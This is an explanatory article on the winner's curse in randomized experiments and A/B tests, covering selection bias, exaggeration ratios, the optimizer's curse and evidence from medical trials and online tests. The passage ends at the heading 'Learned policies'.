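# The winner's curse in experiments: why the effects of chosen treatments are overestimated, and how to correct the estimates and the launch decision

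## What happens when an experiment's result decides what gets launched?

A treatment chosen because it did well in an experiment tends to do less well afterwards than the experiment indicated. This is called the winner's curse, and it happens even when the experiment was honest and well run. It requires only that the measurements vary somewhat by chance and that people act on the better-looking ones.

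A randomized experiment is the standard way to find out what a change does. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which gets the change, or a control group, which does not. The difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the effect. An online shop can show a new checkout page to half of its visitors. A ministry can fill a job-training scheme by lottery and compare the earnings of applicants who did and did not get a place. A drug company runs a small trial before it pays for a large one. Someone then uses the result to decide whether to ship the page, extend the scheme or start the larger trial.

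*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes technology companies' platforms that run thousands of tests at once. Teams use the results both to decide what to launch and to estimate how much a launch, or a whole year of launches, was worth. Using the same noisy estimate for both purposes causes problems.

### One test and its numbers

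In the checkout page example, using invented figures, the shop sends 7,200 visitors to the old page and 7,200 to the new one. On the old page, 720 visitors (10.0%) buy something, compared with 806 (11.2%) on the new page. The raw estimate of the effect is the difference, +1.2 percentage points.

The true effect is the average change the new page would cause across the whole population of visitors. Nobody can observe it directly, because each visitor in the test sees either the old page or the new one. The raw estimate equals the true effect plus sampling noise, which comes from the random assignment of visitors to groups. The standard error is the typical size of that noise, about 0.5 points in this test. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visitors, so halving it would require four times as many, or 28,800 in each group.

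An estimate is unbiased if its noise averages out to zero over repetitions. Suppose the page's true effect is +0.3 points and the shop could rerun the test a thousand times. About 950 of the estimates would lie between −0.7 and +1.3, and the average of all thousand would be very close to +0.3. The fifty highest estimates would average far more than +0.3, even though they came from the same sound test, because unbiasedness is a property of the full thousand.

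A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from +0.2 to +2.2 points. If analysts computed such intervals in many valid studies, on average 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading that percentage as the probability that any single computed interval contains the true effect.

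The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the page made no difference and every other assumption behind the calculation held. The two-sided p-value, which counts departures in both directions, is 0.016 here, and the one-sided p-value, which counts only those in the direction of interest, is 0.008. Greenland and colleagues recommend the one-sided version for questions such as whether a new drug prolongs survival at least as well as the standard one. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value, usually the two-sided one, is 0.05 or less. In this test, that means a raw estimate of at least +0.98 points or at most −0.98.

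One of those "other assumptions" is that nobody singled the result out because its p-value was small. This assumption is easy to forget, and a team violates it whenever it discusses only the significant tests at a launch meeting.

Power is the probability that a test will reach significance when the true effect is a stated size. If the new page added 0.5 points, this test would have only 17% power. Researchers often design tests for 80% power, which, with this standard error, would require a true effect of 1.4 points.

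Even trained readers get these definitions wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the treatment does nothing, so they take 0.016 to mean that the treatment is "more than 98% certain to work". The analyst can't calculate that probability from the test alone, because it also depends on what such treatments usually do, which the analyst has to know or assume.

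### The example programme

That extra knowledge is the prior, the distribution of true effects among comparable treatments before anyone looks at the present experiment. The analyst combines the prior with the new evidence to get another distribution, called the posterior.

Suppose the shop tests many changes a year. In this example programme, each change's true effect θ is drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of −0.1 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.5, written N(−0.1, 0.5²). Every test has a standard error of 0.5, and its raw estimate is x = θ + ε, where the noise ε is drawn independently from N(0, 0.5²).

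The average change in this programme is slightly harmful, and 42% of changes help. Programmes at real companies may well be similar. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) expect that most challengers to an already optimized default won't improve on it. About one change in 740 has a true effect of 1.4 points or more, the size that the shop's tests would detect with 80% power.

The checkout page's estimated effect of +1.2 points is probably too high, even though it is 2.4 standard errors above zero and the whole confidence interval is positive. A manager who takes the estimate at face value will expect a 12% relative increase in purchases, or 12,000 extra buyers a month from a million visitors. In this programme, about one test in 30 yields a raw estimate of +1.2 or higher, but only about one change in 215 has a true effect that large, so at least 85% of those high estimates must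 be overestimates. The test raises the probability that the checkout page helps at all from 42% to 94%, but the probability after the test that it helps by 1.2 points or more is only about 3%.

### Passing a bar, or beating the others

The shop can set a launch threshold and roll out every change whose raw estimate is at least that high. Mudd and colleagues assume roughly this rule and call it typical of business units that optimize a single metric, such as revenue. With a threshold of +0.98, about 6% of tests in the example programme lead to a launch. The shop judges each change on its own result, so it may launch nothing after a quarter of poor results.

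The shop can instead test several changes together and launch the one with the highest estimate. Berman and colleagues call this "pick-the-best" and give the example of a mega-study, in which researchers compare many interventions at once and policymakers adopt the winner. There is always a winner, even if none of the candidates works. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that in the extreme case where all the candidates are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

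The two rules also behave differently when the quality of the ideas drifts. Arbuzov simulated 100 candidates for 10 places, with a pool that got better or worse without the selectors' knowledge. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the quality that a perfectly informed selector would have got, whatever the drift. A bar fixed in advance captured between 64% and 85%, mostly because places stayed empty. Empty places are a loss for a hiring committee, but a shop has no quota of checkout pages to fill, and launching nothing is the right result if none of this year's ideas is any good.

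Many real decisions combine the rules. In what Berman and colleagues call a "champion-challenger" experiment, a well-tested default is already running, and the best of the new versions must beat it by enough to justify switching. Luck can therefore help the best challenger twice, first in beating the other new versions and then in beating the default by the required margin.

### Where the names come from

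The idea behind the winner's curse is regression to the mean, which Galton described in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Children of unusually tall parents were tall too, but on average they exceeded the population's mean height by only two-thirds as much as their parents did. Galton attributed this to more distant ancestors, who diluted the parents' contribution. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, argues that the effect is statistical, not genetic, because unusually tall children also have parents who are, on average, closer to ordinary height.

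A simulation in the same article selects people by a cutoff, much as a launch threshold selects treatments. Senn generated two blood-pressure readings for each of 1,000 people who got no treatment in between. The population as a whole did not change, but among the 285 people whose first reading exceeded the usual cutoff for hypertension, the average fell by more than 2 mmHg at the second reading. A doctor who followed up only those patients would have seen an improvement and might have credited it to any pill they had been given.

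The phrase "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. According to AAPG Explorer, Atlantic Refining won almost every tract it bid for at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico in the early 1960s, but it had overbid so badly that its budget suffered for a couple of years. Three of the company's researchers, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, worked out why and coined the term in a 1971 paper. Each bidder's experts estimate what a tract is worth. Even if these estimates are right on average, some are too high and some too low, and, in the paper's words, "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modeled the hypothesis formally and found that it holds much more generally.

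It is less clear whether the oil companies lost money. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another, with different assumptions about prices and discount rates, that found the firms made a profit. Even in the more favourable analysis, 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler therefore distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the harsher version, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. The milder version requires only that the tract be worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the winner may still make a profit. Experimenters mostly face the milder version, in which the new checkout page probably does help, but by less than 1.2 points.

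In an auction, many firms estimate the value of one object, whereas a company with a testing programme estimates the value of many. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the second situation the optimizer's curse. Their paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. It proposed adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, a form of shrinkage. The paper cites earlier work, including a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects and a 1984 article by Harrison and March on "postdecision surprises". Writers on online experiments now tend to use "winner's curse" for both situations.

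### Belief and action

Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the error lies in the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions are worth. The decisions themselves need not be bad, though the name obscures this. Anyone with a promising result therefore has to decide both what to believe about the true effect of the chosen treatment and whether to launch it.

Correcting the estimates can improve the forecast without improving the launch decision. Suppose two checkout pages have true purchase rates of 10.4% and 10.1%, but the test measures them at 10.2% and 11.0%, so the shop launches the worse one. Its forecast is 0.9 points too high, and its regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option, is 0.3 points. Lowering both estimates by half a point reduces the forecast error to 0.4 points but leaves the regret at 0.3, because the same page still has the higher estimate.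 Berman and colleagues therefore recommend uncorrected estimates for choosing between two treatments and a corrected one for predicting how the winner will perform, unless the treatments differ greatly.

Correcting an estimate can still change the launch decision. A page that must add 0.8 points to cover its upkeep passes on a raw estimate of +1.2 but may well fail on a corrected one. Somebody therefore has to make the correction exactly once. At Atlantic, several people corrected for the same problem. Capen told AAPG Explorer that after the company had overbid, everyone knew the bids had to come down. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success and the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, although Campbell had already taken off about 30%. After all these reductions, the company bought nothing at the next sale.

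## Why is the estimate of a chosen treatment too high when every estimate is unbiased?

Noise that raises a treatment's estimate also raises the chance that the treatment will be launched. The estimates for launched treatments are therefore too high on average, even though the errors average out to zero across all tests. The size of this bias depends on the true effect, the standard error and the selection rule. Launching any treatment that passes a threshold and choosing the best of several treatments are different selection rules, so they need separate derivations.

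### Launching everything above a threshold

Suppose the shop could test one page over and over. The page's true effect is +0.5 points, the standard error is 0.5, and the shop launches whenever the raw estimate is at least +0.98. Call the true effect θ, the standard error s and the threshold c. Each raw estimate is x = θ + sz, where z is the noise measured in standard errors, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate reaches the threshold when z is at least

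a = (c − θ)/s = (0.98 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.96.

Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. The share of tests that pass is 1 − Φ(a), here 17%. The average noise in those tests is the integral of zφ(z) from a upward, divided by 1 − Φ(a). The slope of the curve at z is −zφ(z), so the integral comes to exactly φ(a). The mean estimate among launches is therefore

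E[x | x ≥ c] = θ + s · φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)).

For this page, φ(a) is 0.252 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.169. Their ratio is 1.49, so noise raises the estimates in passing tests by an average of 1.49 standard errors, or 0.75 points. The average estimate for a launched treatment is therefore 1.25 points, two and a half times the true effect.

The estimates are still unbiased across all tests. The 83% of tests that fall short of the threshold average 0.35 points, and the weighted average of 1.25 and 0.35 is 0.5. But the shop makes no forecast for a page it doesn't launch, so its forecasts leave out the low estimates that would balance the high ones.

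With the same standard error and threshold, other true effects give the following results.

| True effect (points) | Share of tests that pass | Mean estimate among launches | Excess over true effect | Estimate ÷ true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.17 | 1.17 | – |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 1.18 | 1.08 | 11.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.7% | 1.21 | 0.91 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 1.38 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
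| 1.4 | 80% | 1.58 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 98% | 2.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

The mean launched estimate barely changes over the first four rows, from 1.17 for a page that does nothing to 1.25 for a page that adds half a point. The normal curve falls so steeply there that most estimates that pass the threshold lie just above it. An average of about 1.2 among launches therefore comes mostly from the threshold, and the shop can learn very little from it about the pages.

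Choosing a fixed share of the tests has the same effect as using a threshold. In the earlier example of a thousand tests of a page with a true effect of +0.3, taking the fifty highest estimates amounts to setting a threshold 1.645 standard errors above the true effect. Those fifty estimates would average about +1.33.

### The exaggeration ratio

The last column of the table is close to the exaggeration ratio that Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed in *Beyond Power Calculations*. This ratio is the expected absolute value of an estimate, given that it is statistically significant, divided by the size of the true effect. It includes significant results in both directions, whereas the shop launches only on positive ones. The difference hardly matters for a true effect of 0.5, because fewer than one in a hundred significant results would be negative. For a true effect of 0.1, 28% would be negative.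 Gelman and Carlin call the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign the Type S (sign) error rate. The exaggeration ratio is the expected Type M (magnitude) error.

The ratio rises as power falls. Gelman and Carlin calculate a ratio of 1.12 at 80% power and find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below 50%. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) illustrates why. Below 50% power, the smallest estimate that can reach significance is larger than the true effect, so every significant result is an exaggeration. The average exaggeration ratio is about 1.4 at 50% power and about 2.9 at 13%, the median power that *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates for a collection of clinical trials.

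The ratio grows without limit as the true effect approaches zero. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 and a p-value of 0.015. But studies of human births mostly find differences of around one point, even for factors such as race or parental age. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.1 points, the overstatement would be 77-fold, and the sign would be wrong almost half the time. The survey was not a randomized experiment, but the same calculation applies to one.

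To calculate the ratio, an analyst needs the true effect, which nobody observes. Using the estimate instead makes the ratio too low, because the estimate is itself inflated. For the checkout page, the raw estimate of +1.2 gives 67% power and a ratio of 1.2, while a true effect of +0.3 gives 9% power and a ratio of 4. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study, for example from a literature review, and they run the calculation for several plausible values.

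*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two statistics don't help analysts design studies properly or interpret the results, and are best used for teaching. It favors a bias-adjusted estimate or the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would reach significance (0.98 points in the shop's test). An analyst can calculate the critical effect size without guessing the true effect. A manager who knows that no estimate under 0.98 could have passed, and who believes most pages are worth a few tenths of a point, can already tell that a passing estimate is probably too high. The exaggeration ratio adds an estimate of how much too high, but its accuracy depends on a guess about the true effect.

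### Why a stricter test exaggerates more

Researchers first established the link between low power and exaggeration mostly by simulation. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derived an exact formula for the exaggeration ratio and studied how it varies. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, then proved a theorem for any unbiased, normally distributed estimate with a known standard error. Among estimates that lie more than k standard errors from zero, the average size exceeds the size of the true effect, whatever that effect is. The excess shrinks as the true effect grows, and increases with the standard error and with k.

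In the shop's case, a page with a large true effect needs little luck to pass, so its passing estimates contain little upward noise. A weak page passes only when noise raises its estimate a lot. Raising the threshold increases the overestimate because it removes the lowest passing estimates. The average of those that remain is higher, but the page's true effect is the same.

The exaggeration ratio depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error. A page that adds 0.5 points in a test with a standard error of 0.5 has the same exaggeration ratio as a drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg in a trial with a standard error of 4. Larger samples reduce the exaggeration by raising the signal-to-noise ratio. With 28,800 visitors in each group of the page test instead of 7,200, the standard error halves to 0.25, and the exaggeration ratio of a significant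 result falls from 2.5 to 1.4. Reaching 80% power would take about 56,000 visitors in each group.

That improvement assumes that the shop launches a treatment when its estimate is statistically significant, so the threshold falls with the standard error, from 0.98 to 0.49. If the shop kept the threshold at 0.98, the estimates that passed in the larger test would still average 2.2 times the true effect. Only 3% of tests would pass, because an estimate would have to exceed the true effect by nearly two standard errors.

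Demanding stronger evidence also increases the exaggeration. If the shop launched this page on any positive estimate, 84% of tests would pass, and the passing estimates would average 1.3 times the true effect. With the usual significance threshold, they average 2.5 times the true effect. If the shop required a p-value of at most 0.005, and so an estimate of at least 1.40, only 3.5% of tests would pass, and their mean estimate would be 1.60, or 3.2 times the true effect. Van Zwet and Cator warn that proposals to make research more reproducible by lowering the significance level may therefore backfire. Stricter thresholds cause the same problem when analysts adopt them because they are testing many hypotheses at once, as in genomics, where the resulting overestimates are well known.

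A stricter threshold can still select better treatments. The theorem holds the true effect fixed, but a programme tests many different changes, and raising the threshold also alters which of them are launched. In the example programme, a threshold of 0.98 leads to launches in about 6% of tests, with a mean estimate of 1.29 and a mean true effect of 0.59. Raising the threshold to 1.40 cuts launches to under 2% of tests, but the mean estimate rises to 1.66 and the mean true effect to 0.78. The average excess grows from 0.69 to 0.88 points, while the mean estimate remains slightly more than twice the mean true effect.

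Teams also use estimates to plan the next experiment, so an overestimate can make that experiment too small. Van Zwet and Cator point out that researchers often base the size of a large trial on a significant pilot study, which tends to have very low power. Suppose the shop's page has a true effect of 0.5, and a first test puts it at 1.25, the average estimate for a launch. A follow-up with 80% power to detect an effect of 1.25 needs about 9,000 visitors in each group, but a test of that size has only about 20% power to detect the true effect. The follow-up will probably fail to reach significance, and the team may wrongly conclude that the page has no effect.

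### What happens to the confidence interval

Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. For the page with a true effect of 0.5, the 95% interval lies entirely above the true effect in 2.5% of all tests. This happens when the estimate is above 1.48, so all of these tests pass the launch threshold. Only 17% of all tests pass, so these misses make up about 15% of launches. The 95% interval therefore contains the true effect in only about 85% of launches, and when it misses, it is always too high.

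van Zwet and Cator prove that this undercoverage is general. Whenever the true effect is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to power of about 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time. The shortfall can be extreme. If a page does nothing at all, a significant result is by definition one whose interval excludes zero, so not one of those intervals contains the truth.

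For true effects just above that cutoff, the problem reverses, and the intervals of significant results cover the true effect slightly more often than 95% of the time. For a true effect of 1.4 points, which the shop's test detects with 80% power, coverage is about 97%. Selection removes all the estimates whose intervals would have fallen entirely below the true effect, but keeps most of the accurate ones. So an interval from a launched test may be too optimistic or a little too cautious, depending on the true effect, which the team doesn't know. In the example programme, however, only about one change in 65 has a true effect of 0.98 points or more, so the shop should worry about intervals that are too optimistic.

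### Picking the best of several

A shop that tests several pages and launches the one with the highest estimate has no fixed bar to clear. The winner's estimate is still too high on average, by Jensen's inequality. This result concerns convex functions, whose graphs curve upward or stay straight, and the maximum is one of them. For such a function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. If n pages have true effects θ₁, …, θₙ and unbiased estimates x₁, …, xₙ, then

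E[max(x₁, …, xₙ)] ≥ max(θ₁, …, θₙ).

The inequality arises because the truly best page sometimes has bad luck. Its low estimate would pull the average down, but when another page has a higher estimate, that estimate is used instead. A high estimate caused by good luck is never replaced by a lower one, so it still pulls the average up.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the winner's estimate is also too high relative to the winner's own true effect. The winner's true effect can't be higher than the best page's. The winner's estimate can't be lower than the best page's estimate, or the best page would have won. So the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's true effect by at least as much as the best page's estimate exceeds the best page's true effect. The latter difference averages zero, because the best page's estimate is unbiased and nobody selected that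 page for its estimate. The proof doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed or independent between pages.

Smith and Winkler show how large the bias can be with an example of three options that are all truly worth zero. The options' estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors. In the shop's test, that would be an average estimated gain of 0.42 points for a page with no effect.

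The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a decreasing rate. It is 0.56 standard errors with two equal options, 1.03 with four, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred. A shop that tested ten pages that had no effect and launched the one with the highest estimate would on average forecast a gain of 0.77 points.

Those figures assume independent noise, but options often share a source of error. Smith and Winkler show the effect with two options that have the same true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher one overstates the value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always agree, the two estimates are equal, so choosing between them adds no bias. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions,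 the bias is larger than with independent errors.

Online experiments often have a shared error of this kind because they compare several new versions with a single control group. If visitors to the old page happen to buy little that week, all the new pages look better, but none gains an advantage over the others. With three equally good pages and a shared control group of the usual size, the winner's expected excess is 0.30 points instead of 0.42.

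### When the options really differ

The forecast is most inflated when the options are equally good, because any lead is then due to luck. When one option is far better than the rest, it nearly always wins, so choosing it adds little bias to its estimate.

Smith and Winkler measured how quickly the bias fades as the options' true values move further apart, using three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ standard errors. The figures in their 2006 paper were wrong, which they attributed in a 2007 correction to an error in the simulation model.

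| Gap Δ between neighbouring options (standard errors) | Expected disappointment, as published in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The bias still shrinks as the gaps grow, but much more slowly than the 2006 figures suggested. With gaps of one standard error, the decision-maker picks the best option almost three times out of four but should still expect to be disappointed by more than half a standard error. The 2006 figures put the expected disappointment at less than half of that.

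In the example programme, the true effects vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of each estimate. If the shop launches whichever of ten changes has the highest estimate, that estimate averages 0.99 points and the true effect averages 0.44. The average overestimate of 0.54 points is smaller than the 0.77 for ten worthless pages, but it is more than half of the effect the shop would forecast.

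### Two errors and the regret between them

The incorrect figures from 2006 match, to within about a hundredth, the average amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. Expected disappointment is instead the average amount by which that estimate exceeds the winner's own true value. The two quantities are equal only when the winner is as good as the best option.

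Berman and colleagues make this distinction explicit and relate both errors to regret. Here, the winner is the treatment with the highest estimate, and the best is the one with the highest true effect.

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true effect. It is the error in a forecast of what the launched treatment will do.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the best treatment's true effect. It is the error in a claim about how much the best of the tested treatments can achieve.
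- Regret, as before, is the best treatment's true effect minus the winner's, so it depends only on which treatment won.

Subtracting the global error from the selective error cancels the winner's estimate and leaves exactly the regret:

selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

In the earlier example of two checkout pages, the forecast for the winning page was its measured rate of 11.0%, which was 0.9 points above its true rate of 10.1%. The better page had a true rate of 10.4%, so 0.3 points of that error were regret. The other 0.6 points were the difference between the winner's measured rate and the better page's true rate.

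The identity holds in every experiment, so it also holds on average. Suppose two pages have true effects of +0.5 and 0 points, and their estimates are independent with a standard error of 0.5. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, so the worse page wins with probability Φ(−0.5/0.71), or 24%. Each such mistake loses half a point, so the average regret is 0.12 points. The winner's true effect averages 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 points, while the higher of the two estimates averages 0.60. That estimate is on average 0.22 points above the winner's true effect and 0.10 points above the better page's true effect, and the difference between these, 0.12 points, equals the average regret.

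For any gap g between two true effects, the average selective error is d·φ(g/d) and the average regret is g·Φ(−g/d). The averages for different gaps are below, in percentage points.

| Gap between the two true effects | Selective winner's curse | Global winner's curse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 1.0 | 0.104 | 0.025 | 0.079 |
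| 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Both errors are largest when the pages are equally good, but regret is then zero because the shop can't choose wrongly. Regret is also small when the gap between the pages is wide, because the shop rarely chooses the worse one. It peaks in between, at a gap of about half a point in this test, where the pages differ enough for a mistake to matter and the test is still too noisy to prevent it reliably.

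The identity also limits what any correction can do. With a gap of 0.5, a shop that subtracts 0.22 points from every winner's estimate will forecast its launches correctly on average, but the corrected estimates will understate the better page's true effect by an average of 0.12 points. If the shop subtracts only 0.10, its estimates will be right on average for the better page but too high for the page it launches. No single adjustment can remove both errors as long as the wrong page sometimes wins, so an analyst has to know which true effect the estimate is meant to describe before correcting it.

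## How large is the overstatement in practice?

Researchers can't observe true effects, so they have to estimate the overstatement indirectly. They can study a large collection of experiments and work out how much of the spread in the estimates is noise, or they can measure a chosen treatment again and use only the new measurement. The results range from almost no overstatement, in a sample of highly cited medical studies, to a factor of more than 200, for a website test with 919 visits.

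### Medical trials

In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn took one result, the primary one where possible, from each of 23,747 randomized health-care trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value, which equals the trial's signal-to-noise ratio plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the noise has the same distribution in every trial, they could remove it from the distribution of z-values and recover the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, though not the ratio for any particular trial.

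They described the z-values as a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero. Each z-value is the true signal plus independent noise with a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from each distribution's variance gives the variance of its true signals. For example, one distribution accounts for 30% of the trials and has a standard deviation of 2.40. Its variance is 5.76, so its true signals have a variance of 4.76 and a standard deviation of 2.18.

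The median true signal is 0.84 standard errors, which gives a median power of 13%. A quarter of the trials have power of 7% or less, and only about 12% reach 80%. Planners usually chose a sample large enough to detect an effect that would matter to patients, but most treatments turned out to have a smaller effect, so the low power doesn't mean that the planners miscalculated.

At the median power, significant estimates average 2.9 times the true effect. When a reader knows only that a trial's result was just significant (a z-value of 1.96), the median overstatement is a factor of 1.7. The second figure is lower mainly because trials with power as low as the median seldom reach significance, so most of the significant results come from trials with higher power, which need less chance error to reach it.

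van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, used 23,551 of the Cochrane trials to work out what a given p-value usually means. They simulated a million trials from the estimated distribution of signals and gave each one an exact replication, with the same true effect and sample size.

| Two-sided p-value | Share of trials | Median of estimate ÷ true effect | A quarter of trials exceed | 95% interval contains true effect | Replication is significant in the same direction |
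|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 1.67 | 3.59 | 97% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 1.74 | 3.51 | 94% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 1.56 | 2.81 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 3% | 1.41 | 2.25 | 87% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 1.35 | 1.95 | 87% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 11% | 1.16 | 1.44 | 89% | 86% |

Results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 have the right sign 95% of the time, but half of them overstate the effect by at least 56%. An exact replication of one would reach significance only 37% of the time, so a failed replication is weak evidence that the first result was a fluke.

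Estimates with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 are typically too high by an even larger factor than significant ones. Small true effects are common in this collection and large ones are rare, so luck probably contributed to any estimate well away from zero, whether or not it is significant.

Across all the significant trials, the median overstatement is only 29%. The fitted distribution implies that their estimates average 3.5 standard errors from zero and their true effects 2.8, a ratio of about 1.3. In the example programme, the mean estimate among launches is 2.2 times the mean true effect, although the median power, about 11%, is close to the Cochrane figure. The main difference is that some medical treatments have very large effects, while almost none of the shop's treatments do. About 7% of the Cochrane trials belong to a distribution whose signals have a standard deviation of 5.6 standard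 errors, and treatments with effects that large reach significance without help from noise.

These figures are averages over very different treatments, and the Cochrane trials are not a random sample of all trials, because a trial enters the database only if somebody decides to review its treatment. The method also assumes that the estimates contain no systematic error. If sponsors or journals have left weak results unpublished, the remaining z-values are too large, and some of that excess will be counted as true effect. The real overstatement would then be larger than the table shows.

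*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* directly compared highly cited studies with other studies of the same question. It found no inflation, as the average ratio of the earlier effect to the later one was close to 1. Always treating the highly cited study as the original raised the ratio slightly, but not significantly. Highly cited studies may have had stronger signals than most, which would make overstatement smaller. Even in the Cochrane data, the median overstatement is just 16% for results with p-values below 0.001.

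### Online tests

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, measured the effect of selection more directly, using 1,026 experiments from one Microsoft product team. They randomly split the traffic in each experiment into two halves, A and B, and estimated the treatment's effect on user engagement in each half. They selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in half A and looked up their estimates in half B, which were still unbiased because half B had played no part in the selection.

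In the selected experiments, the positive effects in half A were too high compared with half B, and the negative ones were too low. The gap was wider in experiments with fewer than 20 million users, and the largest effects needed the least correction. Deng and colleagues show this in a graph but give no average ratio. Even if none of the 1,026 changes had any effect, about 103 would have passed a p-value cutoff of 0.1, so luck may account for many of the 168 that did.

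They also report results for a second set of over 1,000 experiments, half of which they kept for evaluation. For an engagement metric, the usual 95% intervals from half A held up in 93% of the 519 evaluation experiments, but in only 81% of the 68 with a p-value below 0.05. For page-loading time, they held up in 94% of experiments overall and 81% of the significant ones. The typical error (root mean squared error) of the uncorrected estimates was higher among the significant results than overall, by 40% for engagement and 50% for loading time.

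This design isolates the winner's curse unusually well. Both halves ran at the same time, on the same product and with the same kind of users, so a change of season or fading curiosity can't explain the gap. Publication bias can't explain it either, because the data came from the team's own tests. The overstatement is somewhat larger than in a normal test, because each half has only half the users and therefore a standard error about 41% larger.

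### The rounded buttons

One case shows how extreme the overstatement can be. Biswas, Abell and Chacko (2023) reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that changing square web elements to rounded ones raised the click-through rate from 7.2% to 11.2%, a relative gain of 55%. Their test had 919 visits and a p-value of 0.037. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues doubted this result in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026). Several of them had reviewed thousands of online experiments, in which relative gains were typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%.

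They arranged three much larger tests. Among 2.9 million users of SeaWorld Orlando's website, the click-through rate was 0.16% higher with rounded buttons. At two Norwegian shopping sites, Obs-BYGG and Obs, with about 2 million users each, it was 0.29% and 0.73% higher. None of the three results was statistically significant. The combined estimate was a gain of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. The original estimate was more than 250 times the combined one.

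The first test had a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so only an observed difference of at least 3.7 points, a relative gain of about 52%, could reach significance. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true gain were 2%, the test would have had 3% power to detect it, and a significant positive estimate would have exaggerated it about 28-fold. If the true gain were 0.21%, the exaggeration would be over 200-fold. Detecting a 2% gain with 80% power would take about 516,000 users for each version.

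The large tests were not exact repeats. The original website no longer exists. The first test counted clicks on a "Contact Us" button, while SeaWorld counted clicks on any button and the Norwegian sites counted clicks on "add to cart". Kohavi and colleagues don't believe these differences could explain such a large gap, and they seem right. But they picked this claim because it looked implausible, so this case is weak evidence of how large the typical overstatement is.

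### Learned policies

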